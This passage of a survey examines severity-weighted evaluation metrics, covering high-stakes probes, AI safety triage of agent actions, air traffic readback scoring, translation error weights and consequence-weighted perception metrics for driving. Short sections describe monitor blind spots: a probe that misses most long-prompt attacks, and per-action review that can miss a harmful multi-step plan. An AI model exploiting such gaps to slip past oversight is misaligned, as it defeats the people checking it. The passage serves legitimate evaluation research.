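where r is the share of high-stakes inputs that the probe finds. The estimate is right if the model errs equally often on both groups, however many inputs the probe misses. There is a reason to doubt that it does. If nothing in the model's activations marks a situation as serious, the probe will probably miss it, and the model may well answer carelessly too.

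A probe's misses can follow a pattern. Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on short prompts, and it missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks in very long prompts. A test set chosen with that probe would contain hardly any long attacks, so the evaluator would learn almost nothing about how the model handles them.

The remedy is to check some unflagged inputs as well and weight the results. The framework for financial documents likewise requires anyone who oversamples critical fields to account for each field's chance of selection when making population estimates. In the example, a random 5,000 of the 98,580 unflagged conversations would include about 29 of the missed ones, each counted as about 20 in the estimate. With only three or four errors among those 29, the estimate would be imprecise, but it would no longer be systematically too low.

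### Is the risk concentrated in a few tasks?

Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that concentrating on the less than 1% of AI tasks that carry catastrophic risk may provide most of the available safety benefit. Spending 100 times the usual amount on 0.1% of tasks raises the total cost by only about 10%. Gooen is mainly thinking of expensive, carefully vetted agents, but the same arithmetic applies to testing.

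In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model, Claude, assessed 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on it. The vast majority seemed low-risk, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. But Anthropic could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and its method excluded types of task that only a few customers perform, which could include some of the most dangerous. Claude also judged each action separately, so it could miss a harmful plan made up of harmless-looking steps.

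A small share of tasks may also carry only a small share of the risk. If errors are equally common everywhere, the 0.8% of tasks that are irreversible would account for half of the expected harm only if an error there did 124 times as much harm as an error elsewhere. Some errors would, but irreversible actions also include less serious ones, such as Anthropic's example of sending an email to a customer.

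Critical tasks are also hard to find. If 0.1% of tasks are critical and the detector performs like the probe at its 1% false-alarm rate, it will select about 1% of all tasks, nearly all of them ordinary. Total spending will roughly double, yet the detector will miss 57% of the critical tasks, which will get the usual treatment. Selective spending therefore needs a far more precise detector, or a second check that removes most false alarms.

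Gooen also suggests designing work so that critical actions pass through a few controlled points, much as companies let only a few employees use the bank account. This seems more promising for agents because it doesn't depend on recognising danger from a description of the task. Gooen concedes that risk might be spread too widely for either approach to work, but doesn't expect it. That possibility seems a more serious concern for personal advice.

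### When the input does not show the stakes

Whether a question is harmless or dangerous can depend on who asks it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Another language model, o3, rated each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without knowing who had asked and once with a profile of the user. Professionals had written the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability.

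The answers typically scored 5, or "safe", without a profile, but the same answers scored 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable users. The exact scores depend on the rating model, which the researchers did not formally validate against human ratings, but the drop appeared for all three models and both subjects.

To test whether users might close the gap by revealing the relevant facts themselves, Kempermann and colleagues added up to five details to each question. Some sets of details were ones users said they would be likely to mention, and others were ones professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither kind of set closed the gap. The same problem would arise for a probe or a person with access only to the message.

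Stakes can also depend on the deployment. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe missed many high-stakes cases among agents using tools. Looking up a share price is routine in most settings but high-stakes if a financial company trades on the answer. An evaluator could attach a user profile or a description of the deployment to each input, then judge the stakes of the two together.

### Who judges the stakes?

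The probe's AUROC measures agreement with GPT-4o, which labelled both the training data and the test data. To check those labels, the researchers rated 20 examples from each test collection themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether the stakes were high or low in 87% of cases, and with one another in 78%. On the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, many of which required cultural knowledge, they agreed with GPT-4o in 75% of cases and with one another in 58%.

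These checks excluded every example that GPT-4o rated from 4 to 7 out of 10. Real traffic includes such examples, so the labels and the probe would probably be less reliable on it.

When high-stakes inputs are rare, even a fairly accurate labeller can produce a subset made up mostly of ordinary inputs. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 inputs are truly high-stakes, and the labeller misses 10% of these and wrongly includes 2% of the others. The labelled subset then has 2,880 inputs, of which 1,980 are ordinary. If the model errs on 10% of high-stakes inputs and 2% of ordinary ones, its measured error rate on the subset will be 4.5% instead of 10%, and a larger sample would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

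The financial framework therefore treats labels as measurements that can themselves be wrong. Two people label each critical field independently, someone resolves their disagreements, and fields that are still ambiguous stay marked as ambiguous. The organisation's business, control and risk owners estimate the size of the losses because they know how the organisation will use a field. A general-purpose model's estimate would usually rest on a guess about that use. For advice to the public, Kempermann and colleagues' results suggest that the judges also need to know who might act on it.

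## How are severity weights set and combined into a score?

Once people have sorted inputs or fields by stakes, an evaluator who wants a single score has to give each class a numerical weight. One wrong altitude might count as much as two wrong radio frequencies, or as much as 200. The evaluator also needs a formula for combining the weights. In the air traffic control study, the formula mattered far more than the weights.

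### Asking the people who do the work

Chang and colleagues took their weights from the 40 controllers' severity ratings, which ran from 0 to 10. Thirty of the controllers worked in China, five in Singapore and five in India. The researchers averaged the ratings, divided each average by the highest one and rounded the results into tiers.

| Information | Average rating | Share of highest | Weight |
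|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Runway | 8.82 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Callsign | 8.78 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Heading | 7.15 | 0.81 | 0.8 |
| Taxiway | 6.67 | 0.76 | 0.8 |
| Waypoint | 6.65 | 0.75 | 0.8 |
| Condition | 5.10 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Frequency | 3.90 | 0.44 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 2.55 | 0.29 | 0.4 |

The tiers are rough. Speed has the same weight as frequency, although the controllers rated it much lower. The questionnaire also left out some fields, such as the name of the controller to contact, so the researchers chose the weights for those fields themselves.

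An average can also hide disagreement. Ratings for conditions, such as "after passing RIVER", had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 for callsigns. Ratings for conditions probably varied more because some conditions keep aircraft apart and others hardly matter. Every condition still gets the same weight of 0.5.

A bigger problem is that ratings from 0 to 10 don't measure ratios of harm. A controller who rates altitude 9 and speed 3 doesn't necessarily think one wrong altitude is as bad as three wrong speeds. The heaviest field in this scheme counts only five times as much as the lightest, whereas the break-even weight in the two-model example was 33. Chang and colleagues present their weights as relative importance, not accident probabilities. An evaluator who wants to calculate cost-weighted risk could instead ask controllers how many wrong frequencies they would accept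 to prevent one wrong altitude. That question would be harder to answer, but it would give the ratio of harms that the calculation needs.

### Choosing weights that keep a ranking stable

Machine translation researchers have weighted errors for years, often without asking anyone about harm when setting the weights. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark errors in human and machine translations and label them major or minor. The researchers gave minor errors a weight of 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors, resampling the data for each weight to see how stable the system ranking was. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. They dropped the "critical" level that many such schemes include, because what counts as critical often depends on the context.

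This procedure is a sensible way to rank general-purpose translation systems. But none of its steps measures harm, so it provides no evidence that a major error does five times as much harm as a minor one.

Choosing weights for a stable ranking can favour the wrong weight. Suppose a system makes, on average, 100 minor errors and one grave error per test set, and both counts vary by chance. If both kinds of error have a weight of 1, the system's total typically varies by about 10% from one test set to the next. If a grave error has a weight of 100 instead, the total varies by about 50%, because it depends heavily on whether the test set triggers zero, one or two grave errors. Anyone looking for a stable ranking would choose the lower weight, even if a grave error really did 100 times as much harm. Collecting more inputs that can trigger grave errors is a better way to deal with the instability.

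Qian, Orăsan and colleagues (2024) also chose weights for stability in *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation*. They scored translations of emotional Chinese social media posts under four sets of weights and compared the rankings across repeated random samples. They kept 1 for minor, 5 for major and 10 for critical errors because these weights gave the most similar rankings, though the similarity was only 0.27, where 1 means an identical order. *LQM* (2026), a translation metric, uses 1, 5 and 25, taken from an older scheme. A critical error counts as much as two major errors in the first study and five in the second, and neither study based its weights on harm to readers.

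In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) stopped using fixed weights for the main score. Their annotators mark major and minor errors, then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. The researchers objected that the 5-to-1 formula penalises long texts, since repeating a passage with two major errors doubles the penalty from 10 to 20. They also noted that it can count one mistake twice if the mistake affects two separate words. In a test on English-to-German translation, the annotators' overall scores matched an independent expert evaluation better than scores calculated from the same annotators' error marks.

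The 2026 human evaluation at WMT, the main machine translation conference, used this method. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the annotators marked 561,481 errors and called 49% of them major. A label that covers half of all errors is too broad to identify the few that would do serious harm. The overall score could still reflect those few, but only if the annotators notice them and weigh them sensibly, and an evaluator can't tell from the score whether they did.

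Judging an error's severity is a separate skill from finding it. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports that human experts and language models often find a major translation error but rate it as much less serious than it is. Language models may also weigh kinds of mistake differently from people. In one version of the task in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025), people's ratings of mistakes about colour and age differed by 20 points on average, while GPT-4o's differed by 2. Newer models may do better, but an evaluator should check a model's severity ratings against people's before using them as weights.

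### Linear and geometric scores

Chang and colleagues combined their weights in two ways. Let wᵢ be the weight of field i, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model got the field right and 0 if it did not. The linear score is an ordinary weighted average:

linear = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The geometric score averages logarithms:

geometric = exp( Σ wᵢ log(ε + mᵢ) / Σ wᵢ )

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula needs a small smoothing constant, ε, which Chang and colleagues set to 0.00001.

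Suppose an instruction contains a callsign (weight 1), an altitude (1) and a condition (0.5), and the model gets only the altitude wrong:

linear = (1 + 0 + 0.5) / 2.5 = 0.60

geometric ≈ 0.00001^(1/2.5) = 0.01

The linear score is compensatory, so the correct callsign and condition offset much of the dangerous altitude error. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer the geometric score, which they also say needs no adjustable severity coefficient.

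The smoothing constant acts as one, however. If ε is 0.01, the same output scores 0.01^(1/2.5), or about 0.16, which is 16 times as high. Chang and colleagues report a sensitivity analysis in which varying ε across four orders of magnitude changed neither the models' ranking nor their scores, at the precision used in the paper. The unchanged ranking is plausible, but the unchanged scores are hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a different ε changes the score of every partly correct instruction. Anyone who adopts the geometric score should choose ε deliberately and publish it alongside the weights.

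The two scores are also more closely related than they look. For an instruction with a single action,

geometric ≈ ε^(1 − linear)

so both put any set of single-action outputs in the same order. They can disagree about the order only when an instruction contains several actions, as 188 of the 500 test messages did, or when someone averages over many messages.

The geometric score is also partly compensatory. If the example instruction had extra fields with a combined weight of 2.5, and the model got them all right, the missed altitude would make up a fifth of the total weight instead of two fifths. The score would rise from 0.01 to 0.10, although the altitude would be just as wrong.

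Chang and colleagues tried another formula as a check:

penalty score = exp(−3 × total weight of the missed fields)

A missed altitude gives a score of 0.05 here, no matter how many other fields are correct. The factor of 3 is explicitly a severity setting, so it is easier to question than a constant that appears to be there only to avoid a mathematical error.

### Separate rates and hard gates

Averaging over a test set makes even a harsh per-message score compensatory, because high scores on some messages offset low scores on others. A model that is perfect on 95% of messages and gets a dangerous field wrong in the other 5% still averages about 0.95.

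*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proves that any weighted average can hide complete failure on a critical field. Suppose amounts of money carry 20% of the weight. A system that misreads every amount but gets everything else right scores 0.80, while a system that is right 75% of the time on every kind of field scores 0.75. The first system ranks higher, although nobody could use it to pay invoices.

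One remedy is the framework's separate error rate for critical fields, which other results can't dilute. Another is its seven hard gates, which are maximum rates for particular kinds of error. A system that exceeds any of these rates fails, whatever its average. A system that meets all seven must also reach a minimum average to pass. The average can then rank the systems that pass.

Each gate applies to the upper confidence bound of the error rate. If a system makes no errors on n independent fields, the 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To show that the error rate is at most 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 error-free fields. For 95% confidence in all seven bounds at once, the evaluator needs about 4,940 error-free fields per gate.

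Gates still require judgement. Someone has to justify the limit, and two systems with nearly the same error rate can get opposite results if the limit falls between them. A gate on amounts also counts a one-cent error the same as a million-euro error, unless the evaluator defines critical errors more narrowly. Still, the manager of a payment process would probably find it easier to say what rate of misread amounts is tolerable than to say how many misspelt descriptions are as bad as one misread amount.

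Severity can also decide what happens to a single field. Under the framework's rule, a person should check a field if

q < 1 − r − c / L

where q is the probability that the system is right, r is the error rate that remains after a check, c is the cost of the check and L is the loss from an error. Suppose a check costs 2 euros and leaves 1% of fields wrong. If an error would cost 500 euros, a person should check any field on which the system is less than 98.6% likely to be right. If an error would cost 10 euros, the threshold falls to 79%.

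### Measuring understated danger

In their readback test, Chang and colleagues used four levels of danger (correct, high, critical and extreme risk) and two measures of how a model understates them:

dangerous downgrade rate = (cases rated below their true level) / (all cases)

weighted downgrade severity = Σ (true level − predicted level) / 3 / (all cases)

The sum in the second measure covers only the understated cases, and 3 is the largest possible gap between levels. GPT-4o-mini had a downgrade rate of 46% and a downgrade severity of 0.163, so the cases it understated were about one level too low on average. Since 300 of the 1,000 readbacks were correct and could not be understated, the model understated 66% of the faulty ones.

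A model could get a perfect 0 on both measures by calling every readback extreme. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B understated the danger in only 3% of cases but chose the right level in 24%. After training, it was right in 94% of cases but understated the danger in 8%. Counting only understatements would make the training look harmful, so an evaluator needs to report overstatements too.

The second measure also treats all steps between levels as equal. Rating a high-risk fault as correct counts as one step, and so does rating an extreme fault as critical, even though the first fault may go unnoticed while somebody will still be alerted to the second.

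### How much the weights changed the results

The table compares three scores for six of the eight models that Chang and colleagues tested without examples or extra training. F1, the standard score, treats every field alike. The last column shows the geometric score when every field has the same weight.

| Model | F1 | Linear | Geometric | Geometric, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
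| GPT-5.1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Chang and colleagues conclude that standard scores overstate how reliable the models are. The geometric scores are much lower, but the controllers' weights explain little of the difference. Replacing them with equal weights changed each model's score by at most about 0.02 and left the ranking as it was. When the researchers applied the weights to F1, every model's score rose slightly, which suggests that the models did a little better on important fields than on unimportant ones. The geometric scores are low because the models often leave an instruction incomplete, and under this formula almost any omission lowers the score sharply.

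The choice of required fields had a much larger effect. When Chang and colleagues made conditions optional, GPT-5.4's geometric score rose from 0.54 to 0.71. Half of the actions that scored below 0.10 were missing a condition, the field whose severity the controllers disagreed about most.

Some of the misses were also less serious than they look. GPT-5.4 kept the number in 86 of the 93 messages with a numeric heading, but it often put it under a neighbouring label, which counts as a miss under the scoring rules.

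The best evidence for the geometric score comes from a comparison with controllers' judgements. Controllers rated 200 model outputs from 1 to 5 for how well they preserved the meaning of the instruction. Their ratings correlated at 0.44 with F1, 0.59 with the linear score and 0.68 with the geometric score. This is a better test than stability because the controllers were judging whether an output was acceptable in operation, but it doesn't show that the score predicts accidents.

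In a second test, controllers chose the safer of two outputs. The geometric score matched their choice in 76% of cases, the linear score in 64% and F1 in 41%. The researchers had picked pairs in which the output with the higher F1 had lost a critical detail, so F1 was bound to do badly.

Chang and colleagues also used severity weights to train models. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the average loss over all the tokens in the desired answer. Their risk-aware version minimises

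Σ αᵢ × lossᵢ / Σ αᵢ

where αᵢ is larger for tokens that belong to critical fields, such as altitudes and callsigns. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's geometric score from 0.11 to 0.52, and risk-aware fine-tuning raised it to 0.69, well above GPT-5.4's score without training.

The risk-aware model went through its training data three times, though, and the ordinary one only twice, so some of its lead may come from the extra training. Its F1 was also higher (0.77 against 0.70). F1 gives no extra credit for critical fields, and longer training would tend to produce this kind of general improvement.

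### When weights can matter

Severity weights sometimes barely change the score. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) gives each of 150 questions about UK building regulations a weight of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance or 1 for general matters. Across 97 runs of a question-answering system, the weighted error rate was on average 0.005 higher than the unweighted rate. For 87 of the 95 runs with full records, the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

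Weighting could not have raised the error rate much on this test, because life-safety questions made up 93 of the 150 and the average weight was therefore 2.57. Even if every error had been on a life-safety question, the weighted rate would have been only 17% higher than the plain rate. The actual shift was about 4%. More extreme weights would not have helped much, because counting only the life-safety questions could have raised the rate by at most 61%. The severity labels were also unreliable. A second, blind rating gave the same weight to only 91 of the 150 questions, which is not much better than chance (a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

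A short formula shows what weighting depends on:

weighted error rate − plain error rate = covariance(weight, error) / average weight

The covariance is positive if errors are more common on heavily weighted inputs. It is zero if errors are equally common at every weight, and then the weights make no difference, however much they vary. For weights to reverse a ranking, the less accurate model must make a smaller share of its errors on heavily weighted inputs than the more accurate model does, by enough to outweigh its higher error rate.

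Translation systems often fail to meet this condition. Freitag and colleagues found that counting only major errors gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with just two neighbours swapping places in each of the two language pairs. In Chinese-to-English translation, the exact weight of minor errors hardly mattered because they added a similar amount to every translator's score, human or machine (0.74 to 0.82 points), while major errors added between 2.71 and 5.08.

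General language models may differ more in how severe their errors are. Wang compared 210 pairs of models using severity ratings from language models. In 31 of those pairs, the two models had error rates within 5 percentage points of each other but clearly different distributions of severity. The count ranged from 7 to 58 depending on how Wang combined the ratings, so it is only a rough guide to how often severity weights could determine which of two similarly accurate models scores better.

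Before asking experts for weights, an evaluator can count each model's errors at every severity level to see whether the weights could change which model wins. If one model has fewer errors at every level, it wins under any positive weights. If it has fewer minor errors but more grave ones, the evaluator can calculate the break-even weight, which is the number of minor errors one grave error must equal for the models to tie. The experts then only have to say whether a grave error is worse than that many minor ones, which is easier than agreeing on an exact weight.

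## Do consequence-weighted metrics predict safer driving?

Translation and air traffic researchers had to choose their severity weights or ask experts for them. In driving, an evaluator can often calculate what an error would lead to, because the positions and speeds of vehicles determine how hard a car must brake. Researchers can also put a detector into a simulated car and count the collisions to check whether a consequence-weighted metric predicts driving safety.

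A detector turns camera images or laser scans into a list of boxes, each with a position, a size and usually a heading and speed. Precision is the share of reported objects that exist, and recall is the share of existing objects that the detector reports. Average precision combines precision at different levels of recall into one number, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over classes such as cars and pedestrians. Half of the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), named after a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes in Boston and Singapore, is mAP. The other half measures how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, heading, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds.

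None of these scores depends on how a mistake would affect the car. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a criticality between 0 and 1. They assume that the car and the object keep their present velocities, and they calculate three quantities: the distance between them now, the shortest distance they will reach, and the time until they reach it. Each quantity x becomes a weight

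κ = max(0, 1 − (x / Z)²)

where Z is a limit that the user sets. The three weights combine into

criticality = 1 − (1 − κ₁)(1 − κ₂)(1 − κ₃)

Suppose the limits are 20 metres for current distance, 20 metres for closest approach and 8 seconds for the time until that approach. A car 18 metres away and driving away has a distance weight of 0.19 and two weights of zero, so its criticality is 0.19. Another car at the same distance will pass within 4 metres in 2 seconds. Its weights are 0.19, 0.96 and 0.94, which give a criticality of almost 1, so missing it counts about five times as much as missing the first car.

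Safety-weighted recall is the total criticality of the objects the detector found, divided by that of all the real objects. Reliability-weighted precision penalises each false alarm by the criticality it would have if it were real, since falsely detecting a car straight ahead could make the vehicle brake unnecessarily.

The combined criticality is 1 whenever any of the three weights is 1. An object on an exact collision course therefore gets a criticality of 1 even if the collision is half a minute away, and a car 5 metres away gets at least 0.94 even if it is moving away. The formula is better at discarding irrelevant objects than at distinguishing urgent objects from less urgent ones.

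Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors under 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to lie within half a metre of the object, the weighted ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations, and when 4 metres was close enough, it differed in 1,425. But many of the detectors had nearly equal ordinary scores. In one combination with especially large changes, the detector with the best average precision (0.837) had a weighted score of 0.877 and lost first place to one with an average precision of 0.835 and a weighted score of 0.881. The two camera-only detectors stayed far behind in the examples the researchers list.

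### Letting a planner decide which errors matter

A planner is the software that chooses the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a vehicle will go in the next four seconds, given a map and the objects around it. For each moment, it assigns a probability to every square of a fine grid. They run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then calculate the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

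PKL = Σₜ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ), with D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here t runs over the coming moments and x over the squares. Pₜ is the planner's distribution of positions given the true objects, and Qₜ is its distribution given the detected ones. D is zero if the two distributions are identical.

Suppose that at one moment the planner gives a 90% probability to having stopped behind a lorry and 10% to having driven on. If the detector misses the lorry and the two probabilities swap, D = 0.9 × log 9 + 0.1 × log(1/9) = 1.76. If the detector misses a car in a nearby car park and the planned path stays the same, D is 0. No one has to choose a weight for distance or speed. When Philion and colleagues deleted objects from scenes, PKL penalised the loss of close and fast vehicles more heavily, while NDS hardly changed.

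They also showed people recruited online two sets of detections for the same scene, each with different artificial errors, and asked which was more dangerous. The researchers chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL's ranking. This is good evidence that PKL is closer than NDS to people's idea of danger when the two metrics disagree. It doesn't show how often they disagree, and some participants' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task. A judgement about a two-second clip also doesn't show whether the car would have crashed.

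PKL and mAP usually rank detectors in a similar order. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) scored every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge and found a rank correlation of 0.93 between the two metrics, where 1 means an identical order. Among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the choice of metric matters most when comparing good detectors.

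PKL also mixes the detector's quality with the difficulty of the driving. At night, the mAP of one laser-based detector fell from 0.65 to 0.39, but its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25 (lower is better). Guo and colleagues suggest that emptier streets make planning easier. An evaluator can use PKL to compare detectors on the same scenes, but a lower PKL at night doesn't show that a detector works better in the dark. Guo and colleagues summarised each detector by its median PKL to limit the influence of outliers. The median hardly moves if a detector makes a serious error in 1% of scenes, so finding high-consequence errors also requires looking at the worst scenes.

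In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), Ceccarelli and Montecchi used PKL to test whether their criticality weights could improve planning. Removing objects with low criticality from a detector's output on ten scenes lowered the median PKL from 22.7 to 9.0. They then kept every highly critical object, even if the detector had little confidence in it. This recovered a bus that the detector would otherwise have missed, but it also let in many phantom objects, and PKL got worse. They conclude that PKL measures how far a path departs from the ideal one, which is not the same as how safe it is. They also concede that there is little evidence so far that criticality makes driving safer.

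### How hard would the car have to brake?

Kaul and colleagues express each error as a physical effort. For a missed object, they calculate the braking that the car would need at each moment to avoid it, and the highest value is the error's maximum deceleration rate. If the object moves at a constant speed, the braking needed is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) towards a stationary car that its detector has missed. The required braking rises until the detector finds the obstacle:

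| Distance at which the detector finds the car | Braking needed (m/s²) | Severity class |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 1.8 | Safe |
| 40 m | 2.7 | Moderate |
| 25 m | 4.7 | Critical |
| 20 m | 6.2 | Imminent |
| 14 m | 10.0 | Imminent |

The last value is about the hardest a car can brake on a dry road. R is the distance between the centres of the two cars, so the formula understates the danger. If both cars are 4.5 metres long, the actual gap between them is 15.5 metres when R is 20 metres, and the car would have to brake at 8.7 m/s².

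For a false alarm, Kaul and colleagues multiply the average unnecessary braking by how long the phantom object lasts, which gives a loss of speed. One phantom lasted 12 seconds and called for mild braking of about 1.5 m/s², so it scored 17.5 m/s. Another called for 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds, so it scored 9.5 m/s. This ranking makes sense as a measure of disruption, but the second phantom would probably be worse for a driver following close behind. The highest score was 200 m/s, or 720 km/h, which is more speed than a car could lose, so the scores are better for ranking errors than for predicting what a car would do. A third metric gives the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object.

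The researchers applied these metrics to three detection systems on two large datasets. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their criticality thresholds, so a raw count of errors is much higher than the number that would require a strong reaction.

Most of the remaining errors are not emergencies either. Before scoring an object, the method checks whether it and the self-driving car could collide, but this check does not account for lanes. Among missed cars rated critical or worse on nuScenes, about 90% were not in the self-driving car's path, and were typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, reduced the number of critical misses (cars and trucks together) from 2,946 to 47, but it could overlook a collision caused by a vehicle changing course. The true number probably lies between the two. Kaul and colleagues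 recommend using the metrics to pick out failures to examine, and say that they cannot replace tests in which the car actually drives.

### Adding the severity of the crash

Hard braking is a measure of urgency, but hitting a pedestrian is worse than denting a bumper. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply an object's criticality by the severity of a collision with it, which they estimate from accident data. For a 40-year-old pedestrian and a car at 50 km/h, their formulas give a 5% chance of death and an 80% chance of death or serious injury. The object part of the score is

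S = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

where c is an object's criticality, and w is criticality times severity if the detector missed the object and zero if it did not. The worst miss counts 16 times and the next one 4 times. Suppose a detector finds nine objects with a criticality of 0.2 but misses one for which criticality and severity are both 1. Recall is 90%, while S is 1 − 16/18.4 = 0.13. Without the factors of 16 and 4, it would be 0.64. The factors make the score much less compensatory.

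EPSM combines this score with another for lane detection, because an undetected car in the next lane matters more if the software has also misjudged where the lane ends. In one simulated scene, a car the detector had missed approached from the left until it hit the test vehicle. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93. Gamerdinger and colleagues used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors. They report that the safety and performance scores agreed in most scenarios.

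### What happened in simulated traffic

The studies that introduced criticality weights, PKL, effort metrics and EPSM all compared detections with recorded or simulated scenes. None included a closed-loop test, which lets the detector's mistakes affect how a car drives and then counts the results.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) ran such a test in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight designs of laser-based detector and saved each after 36 and 72 hours, giving 16 detectors. They ran each one in the same simulated car, with the same planner, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. They then correlated each metric with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines how much of the route the car completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

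| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision adjusted for heading | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The signs are left out, so a higher number always means a better prediction. NDS predicted both outcomes best. The two planner-based metrics were clearly worse at predicting collisions, though one came close to average precision on the driving score. Both measure the distance in metres between the paths planned with true objects and with detected objects, unlike PKL, which compares whole distributions of positions.

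Part of NDS's lead over average precision comes from how it matches detections to objects. NDS counts a detection as correct if its centre is near the object's centre, while ordinary average precision requires the boxes to overlap. When Schreier and colleagues removed the accuracy measures from NDS and kept only this rule, the correlation with the driving score was 0.82, slightly higher than for average precision. The accuracy measures each contributed a little, and together they account for most of the lead.

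The simplest consequence weight predicted collisions better than any metric in the table. Weighting average precision by the inverse of each object's distance, so that near objects counted more, raised the metric's correlation with collisions from 0.90 to 0.955. But its correlation with the driving score fell, because the weighting gives higher scores to cautious cars that complete less of the route. Whether consequence weighting helps therefore depends on which outcome an evaluator wants to predict, and collisions are more relevant to safety than the driving score.

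Small differences in the table mean little. With 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.95, and the detectors come in pairs of the same design, so the real uncertainty is larger. The sample also includes half-trained detectors, and a wide spread of quality tends to raise the correlation for any sensible metric. The drop from 0.93 to 0.47 that Guo and colleagues found suggests that the order of the best few may be much harder to predict. Still, the offline metrics took about four minutes to calculate, while the driving test took three days per detector, so a correlation this high makes the metrics useful for discarding bad detectors early.

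### How much depends on the planner

Schreier and colleagues name their reliance on one planner, PlanT, as a major limitation, since another planner might respond to different features of the detected objects. This limits all their results, but it is a weak explanation for the poor performance of the planner-based metrics, because the researchers calculated those metrics with the same planner that drove the car. A metric based on one planner and tested with another would probably have done worse.

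A better defence is that a change in the planned path is a poor measure of harm. Li and Yang (2023) made this argument against PKL in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, before the CARLA study appeared. A car may make a wide but harmless detour around a traffic cone that isn't there, while a small error in a real cone's position may barely change the path and still make the car hit it. Li and Yang therefore use the value the planner assigns to each possible action, and calculate how much an error lowers the right action's value relative to the others.

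In one of their examples, a car can drive on or brake hard. Hitting a cone costs 10 and hard braking costs 5. The cone is actually at the side of the road, so driving on costs nothing and is better by 5. The detector places the cone in front of the car, which makes driving on seem worse by 5. This 10-point shift in preference is the error's score. If the detector had misplaced the cone but still put it somewhere harmless, the score would be zero.

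This method can rate missing a distant obstacle as worse than missing a close one, contrary to the usual assumption. Li and Yang simulated a car that needs about 30 metres to stop. By their measure, missing a stationary obstacle at 30 metres was worse than missing it at 20, because at 20 metres the car would have hit it anyway. PKL and a distance-weighted metric both rated the miss at 20 metres as worse. Li and Yang's ranking is right for a single moment, but a detector that misses an obstacle at 20 metres has often missed it at 30 too, so an evaluator should score the car's whole approach to the obstacle.

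Ten drivers compared 258 pairs of scenarios with real detection errors on which the metrics disagreed. They agreed with Li and Yang's metric over NDS in 82% of comparisons and over PKL in 61%. As with PKL, this evidence consists of opinions about danger, and the metric has not yet been tested in the way Schreier and colleagues did.

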